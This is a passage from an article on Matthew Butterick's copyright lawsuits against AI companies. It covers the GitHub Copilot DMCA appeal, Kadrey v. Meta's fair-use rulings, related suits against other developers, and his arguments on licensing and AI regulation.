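The CMI claims then failed twice in 2024 for another reason. Tigar read section 1202(b) as applying only when a defendant makes an identical copy of a work without its CMI, a rule that lawyers call the identicality requirement. In the second ruling, which he unsealed on 5 July, he agreed with the defendants that the programmers had not found a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work". The examples that the programmers called "essentially verbatim" did not meet the requirement. He let the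 claims over the open-source licences go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers* (2024) reported.

The identicality requirement is easy for judges to apply because they can compare two texts and see whether they match. Bersh favours it for AI systems because an exact match makes the missing notice obvious and companies can take technical steps to avoid exact matches. The programmers answered that nothing in the statute refers to identical copies. They argued that someone who deletes an author's name has still removed it, even if they then rename a few variables. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, supported them on appeal, since newspapers and magazines also lose their bylines and notices when others rework their articles.

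### The appeal

A party that loses a ruling in an American federal court must usually wait until the whole case ends to appeal. On 27 September 2024 Tigar let the programmers appeal at once on section 1202(b) and paused the rest of the case. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed in December to hear the appeal.

By then other district judges had disagreed about identicality, and both sides expected the appeal to settle it. But the defendants called the identicality requirement a straw man and said that the statute requires the actual removal of copyright management information from an existing work. For example, one programmer might copy a file containing a forty-line function and delete the author's name and licence from the top. Another might read the function, close the file and later write a very similar one with no name or licence. Only the first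 has removed anything, however similar the two results are. The defendants said that Copilot was like the second programmer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Public Knowledge (2025), which campaign for users' rights online, filed a brief on the same side. EFF often opposes large technology companies, but it worried that the programmers were turning a rule against stripping credit into a general duty to give it. Anyone whose work resembled somebody else's could then be sued for leaving out that person's name. In *Appellants' Reply Brief*, Saveri, Young and Butterick (2025) denied that they were seeking a right to attribution and said they had alleged the removal of credit from existing works.

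Their case contained two accounts of when the removal happened. Under the output theory, Copilot removed CMI when it gave a user someone's code without the notice. Under the input theory, the defendants removed it earlier, when they took in the code for training. Jesse Panuccio, who argued the appeal for the programmers in February 2026, relied on both, according to a report excerpted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

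### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 16 September 2026, a three-judge panel ruled against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Miller (2026). The programmers did win on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered a real injury or faces a serious threat of one. The defendants argued that the named programmers could not show this, but the panel found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

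The output theory failed because the programmers had not adequately alleged the removal of CMI. In the panel's view, they had described Copilot as a tool that creates new works, which "never contained that information." A plaintiff must allege that someone removed or altered CMI on a copy of an existing work, not just that a similar work lacks it.

This is a sensible reading of the word "remove", but it fits some outputs better than others. It fits well when Copilot writes a new function in a common style, because no one's name has been removed. But when Copilot reproduces forty lines of someone's file almost word for word and leaves out the notice, the author loses the credit just as if a person had deleted it. The panel's answer depends on how Copilot produced the text, which a user can't see on the screen.

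The panel did not decide the input theory because it held that the programmers had forfeited it by failing to raise it properly. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not made it clear enough to the court that they wanted to pursue it. The failure hurt their case because the input theory fits the panel's reading of the statute much better. Training begins with existing copies, many of which have notices, and a company that deleted those notices while preparing the files would literally have removed CMI. Another plaintiff could still make that claim, but would need evidence of the deletion. GitHub's statement about the change to Copilot could also count against that claim, because if an early version could reproduce notices, it had probably learned them from files that still had them.

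Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision for EFF as a win for internet users and programmers. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, went further in *Doe v. Github* (2026), subtitled "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case". The ruling is narrower than that subtitle suggests, because the panel did not decide whether training on public code is fair use. It also did not rule out that Copilot's output can infringe copyright, since the programmers had not sued for infringement. CCIA itself accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA, and that a close similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed CMI from one of them.

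Two claims for breach of contract remain in the district court. The programmers have to show that the open-source licences bound the defendants and that the defendants broke the terms, for instance by supplying code without the credit its author required. They do not have to prove for these claims that anyone removed a notice. Nearly four years after Butterick and Saveri filed the case, no court had approved a class or ruled on whether Copilot breaks those licences.

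## The later suits and his views on AI and law

The Copilot suit brought Butterick and Saveri clients from outside programming, and the concept artist Karla Ortiz was among the first. In January 2023 she, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the painter Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt, all of which offered tools that make pictures from written descriptions. Stability had trained its generator on images from a public list of billions of web addresses. Artists could search the list, and McKernan's portfolio was on it. McKernan, who designs covers for fantasy novels, told Bloomberg Law that if the suit failed, "I might quit altogether."

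The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI that June, and in July the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued both OpenAI and Meta. Silverman had gone to high school with Butterick in New Hampshire, and she said on her podcast that he had been smarter than all the teachers and that they knew it. He asked her to join partly to get the cases noticed. Her claims concerned her memoir, *The Bedwetter*.

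ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright suits, lists most of the cases below.

| Defendant | Filed | Main claim | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, Midjourney and others | January 2023 | Copied artists' images to train image generators | Judge let key claims proceed, August 2024 |
| OpenAI | June and July 2023 | Copied books to train ChatGPT's models | Joined with other suits in New York; fair-use motions before the judge, autumn 2026 |
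| Meta | July 2023 | Copied books to train LLaMA | Authors lost on training, June 2025; file-sharing claims continue |
| NVIDIA | March 2024 | Copied books to train language models | Dispute over evidence, October 2026 |
| Apple | September 2025 | Copied pirated books to train Apple Intelligence | Joined with two similar suits |

The NVIDIA dispute concerns a download made after July 2024, the agreed cutoff for evidence. NVIDIA's lawyers disclosed the download, but the company argues that it does not justify reopening the search for evidence, according to PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download made after the July* (2026). Butterick's firm also lists two suits from 2024, one against Databricks over its Mosaic language models and one by artists against Google over its image generator.

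Butterick filed the Apple suit with a different firm, Keller Rohrback, and Saveri's firm brought its own case against Apple a month later. Butterick writes on his firm's site, "The tech world told us to adapt. Wish granted." By November 2026 he was also offering research and advice to other lawyers with AI cases.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Silverman, Golden and Kadrey accused Meta of copying their books to train LLaMA, its family of language models. They also claimed that the model itself infringed their copyright because it had absorbed their books, and that all its output therefore did too. At a hearing in November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria told Saveri that his head "explodes trying to understand that".

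Copyright covers adaptations, such as a translation or a film, but an adaptation has to take some of the author's expression. A language model is a set of numbers that a computer uses to predict text, and Chhabria saw no way to call it an adaptation of any of the authors' books. A model's answer about how to boil an egg is not an adaptation of *The Bedwetter* either, because it takes nothing from the book. He dismissed every claim except the one over copying books for training. Meta had not asked him to dismiss that one, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026).

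The theory did better in the artists' case. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists argue that Stability's model contained "compressed copies" of their pictures. This was an early ruling, and they would still need evidence that the pictures were in the model.

Chhabria decided the training claim on 25 June 2025, by which time thirteen authors were suing. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta had tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than expected. It then downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that give away books whether or not they are under copyright.

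In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying was fair use on the evidence before him. He called the copying "highly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from the books' original one. The authors wrote the books for people to read, and Meta copied them to build a tool that could write, translate and answer questions. But he treated harm to the market for the books as the most important factor, and considered three ways Meta might have caused it.

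One argument was that Llama might give readers the books for free. But Meta had trained it not to repeat long passages, and in tests it reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books. Another was that Meta had deprived the authors of fees for training licences. Chhabria thought this circular, because anyone who makes fair use of a book avoids paying for it. Counting the missing fee as harm would therefore defeat every fair-use defence. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reported that he called both arguments "clear losers".

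Chhabria took the remaining possibility, market dilution, much more seriously. A program that can generate endless spy novels might reduce sales of human-written ones, even if it never repeats a sentence from them. He thought this could often defeat a fair-use defence, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it. The lack of evidence is surprising, since Butterick had been saying publicly since early 2023 that AI systems might replace the work they were trained on. By 2025, though, another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, was leading the case.

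Two days later Chhabria also rejected a claim under section 1202(b) that Meta had stripped copyright notices from the books. The claim resembled the input theory in the Copilot suit. Chhabria had found that the training was fair use, so he concluded that Meta had no infringement to hide.

The authors still had a claim about how Meta got the books. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. In November 2024 the authors had accused Meta of distributing their books this way. A year later they asked to add a claim that the uploads had also helped other people infringe.

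Chhabria "reluctantly" allowed the distribution claim in March 2026, in his *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026). The authors' lawyers said they had delayed because Meta had only just produced its most important evidence about the uploads. Chhabria called this "a bunch of doubletalk", because they had known enough to make the claim in 2024. He accused them of attacking Meta to distract from their own mistakes, and singled out Boies Schiller but did not name Butterick. He allowed the claim mainly because refusing it could have hurt other authors, who had done nothing wrong.

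Those other authors are also free to sue over training. Meta had agreed that Chhabria should rule on the thirteen named authors' claims before deciding whether they could represent a class, so its victory binds only those thirteen. By late October 2026, Chhabria had linked *Kadrey* to a class action by publishers including Elsevier and to three more suits by authors, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

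In June 2026, the thirteen plaintiffs asked to appeal early over Meta's use of shadow libraries, but not over Judge Chhabria's finding that they lacked evidence of market dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Chhabria refused in July because he wanted to send the issue to the Ninth Circuit with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. His March schedule set the hearing on the file-sharing claims for February 2027.

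### "Will AI obliterate the rule of law?"

Butterick published this essay in spring 2023, when he had filed only the Copilot and image-generator suits. Critics were describing artists who objected to generative AI as Luddites. He replied that working artists depend on technology, and that he needed four programming languages to run his own type business. He accepted competition and even the loss of some jobs to new tools, but he objected that many AI companies had built their products on "massive violations of law".

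He also disputed the idea that artists can easily enforce their rights. He tolerates copies of his work that are barely legal, and illegal ones if they are minor or would cost him more to fight than to ignore. He goes after the rest only when they threaten his business. His online font shop runs on the honour system because enforcement would be "financially irrational" even for a lawyer. A class action can make enforcement worthwhile, since many people with small claims share the same lawyers.

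Butterick's larger argument starts from a 2016 article by the law professor James Grimmelmann, who observed that copyright law largely ignores reading by machines. Someone can have a computer process a million books for nothing, while a person who wants to read a few of them closely has to pay. Grimmelmann worried that this would encourage people to hand their reading to machines. Butterick extended the worry to all kinds of decisions. He predicted that companies would use AI because it could "get away with everything that we can't", and he called this "human-behavior laundering". For example, a health insurer might use AI to drop its least profitable customers, and its competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

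Companies do not escape the law by using software. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks American law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision, and in his suits Butterick seeks to hold companies responsible for what their systems copied. But he is right that discrimination may be harder to prove when software makes the decision. A human loan officer might leave a memo explaining it, but an AI system may leave nothing that a rejected customer could use in court. People also tend to trust a computer's answer too readily, so they may never ask for the reasons behind it.

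Butterick saw another problem with these systems. Training on human behaviour teaches them what people do, while law sets out what people should do. Suppose a bank trains a model on thirty years of its loan decisions. If staff unfairly refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the model will learn to refuse them too, and it will look accurate when the bank checks it against those decisions.

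In AI research, "alignment" means making systems behave as people intend. Butterick was scathing about the best-known method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind the judges prefer. He objected that companies hired low-paid foreign workers to do the judging. He also doubted that companies would keep paying for safety, saying that Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon had disbanded teams working on AI ethics and safety while spending more on AI. These are reasonable complaints about the companies. But the technique partly answers his own objection, because it lets people tell a model what it should do, although their judgements may not match the law.

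He made two main proposals. Companies would have to disclose what data they trained on, much as food companies label ingredients, and people could ask for a human to review a decision about them. He compared the second to airport security, where a traveller can refuse the metal detector and ask for a manual search. Human review would cover job and loan applications and medical records. The White House had proposed something similar in its AI Bill of Rights, but he criticised it for not requiring companies to disclose training data.

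Disclosure would have helped his own clients, since a public list let artists discover their work in Stability's training data. A right to human review would do less about hidden bias, because a reviewer who sees one application at a time cannot easily spot a pattern across thousands.

Butterick doubted that Congress would act, because the technology industry lobbied heavily and pension funds depended on its shares. He was also wary of what lawmakers might trade away in a new statute, and preferred to see what existing law could do. He expected the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to play an early part, since it had already made some companies delete models along with improperly obtained data. He expected private lawsuits to fill some of the gap.

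### Google Books and Warhol

AI companies often defend training by citing *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google had scanned millions of books without permission to build a searchable database that showed short snippets, and a federal appeals court held that this was fair use. Butterick told Lawyerist in early 2023 that a search index directs people to the original work, whereas an image generator gives them a picture and no way to find the artists behind it. Google Books may lead someone to buy a novel, but a person who gets a book cover from Midjourney may no longer need to hire an artist like McKernan.

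He also relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs to magazines, so the Court held that the two images served essentially the same purpose, and that this counted against fair use even though Warhol had changed the look of the picture. By the same reasoning, a generator that produces book covers competes with cover artists for work.

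Deciding which use to compare is difficult. Goldsmith's case was about one picture in one magazine. AI companies ask judges to look at training, in which they copy works to build a general tool, and Chhabria found that purpose highly transformative two years after *Warhol*. The argument continues in the OpenAI litigation in New York, where the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief arguing that *Warhol* seriously weakens the older decisions AI companies rely on.

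Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt and the Copia Institute, a think tank, thought the authors' suits misunderstood copyright altogether. In Techdirt's *A Bunch Of Authors Sue OpenAI Claiming Copyright Infringement*, he argued that a model reads books and learns from them as people do. The authors had shown that ChatGPT could summarise their books, which he compared to a schoolchild writing a book report. Masnick was right about the summaries, since copyright does not protect the facts of a plot. His claim that training involves no copying is weaker, because Meta had to download the books before it could train on them and argued that the law allowed this copying.

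Butterick answered the comparison with human learning by saying that people do not need to copy millions of books to learn. He also complained to Bloomberg Law that companies say a model learns like a human when this helps them, but call it a black box when it does "something nasty". Chhabria came to a similar view about the market, reasoning that using books to teach children to write does not give one person the means to produce countless competing works.

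Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who was then representing Meta and Stability AI, predicted in 2023 that the companies would "ultimately win" on training. Meta won against the thirteen authors, but because they lacked evidence, so the result only partly supports his prediction. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), Williams reported that the question was still unsettled in November.

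The OpenAI litigation will test market dilution next. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss the theory, according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition". A comedian cannot stop someone else from publishing a funny memoir, however many sales she loses, and the group sees no reason why a computer's help should change that. The counterargument is that the AI company copied her book to build the competing product, which an ordinary rival would not have done. That supports paying her for the copy more than it supports protecting her from every new memoir.

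### Licensing

Butterick wants AI companies to make deals with creators. His favourite comparison is Napster, which let people share music for free until lawsuits shut it down. Apple and Spotify then built services with licences from rights holders. He told Lawyerist that people were right to say internet music was here to stay and right to call Napster infringement. He also pointed to Shutterstock, a stock-photo company that he believed had trained an image generator only on pictures it had the rights to use.

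The interviewer, Zack Glaser from Nashville, objected that musicians do not earn enough from streaming. Butterick conceded that the deals might not have been fair, but said they were at least legal. That is a limited defence of licensing for artists who hope to make a living from it. Their income would depend heavily on who negotiates for them and whether the money goes to them or to the companies that own their work.

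Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a more optimistic lesson from music. She told Bloomberg Law that streaming had opened the industry to more people and that artists were already using AI to improve their work, so creators should not rush to treat new technology as an enemy. Butterick says he is not against AI and has used AI techniques in his own page-layout software. But he fears that if companies do not pay creators, fewer people will be able to make new work, and the companies will have less to train on.

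Companies have little reason to pay for the copyrighted work they train AI on if courts decide that such training is fair use. Butterick told Lawyerist that this explained why GitHub's chief executive had defended Copilot by citing fair use instead of the site's terms of service. The terms covered only code on GitHub, while fair use could cover everything online.

So far, claims about piracy have given authors more bargaining power than claims about training. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, in a case that Butterick did not bring. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* describes the settlement as resolving claims that the company had pirated their books. An earlier ruling in that case had accepted that training could be fair use. Butterick's complaint against Apple, filed less than three months after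 that ruling, also includes a piracy claim. His clients argue that copying books from shadow libraries was illegal however Apple used them afterwards. A company could avoid that claim in future by buying one copy of each book, but an author would earn far less from that than from the continuing licences Butterick has in mind.
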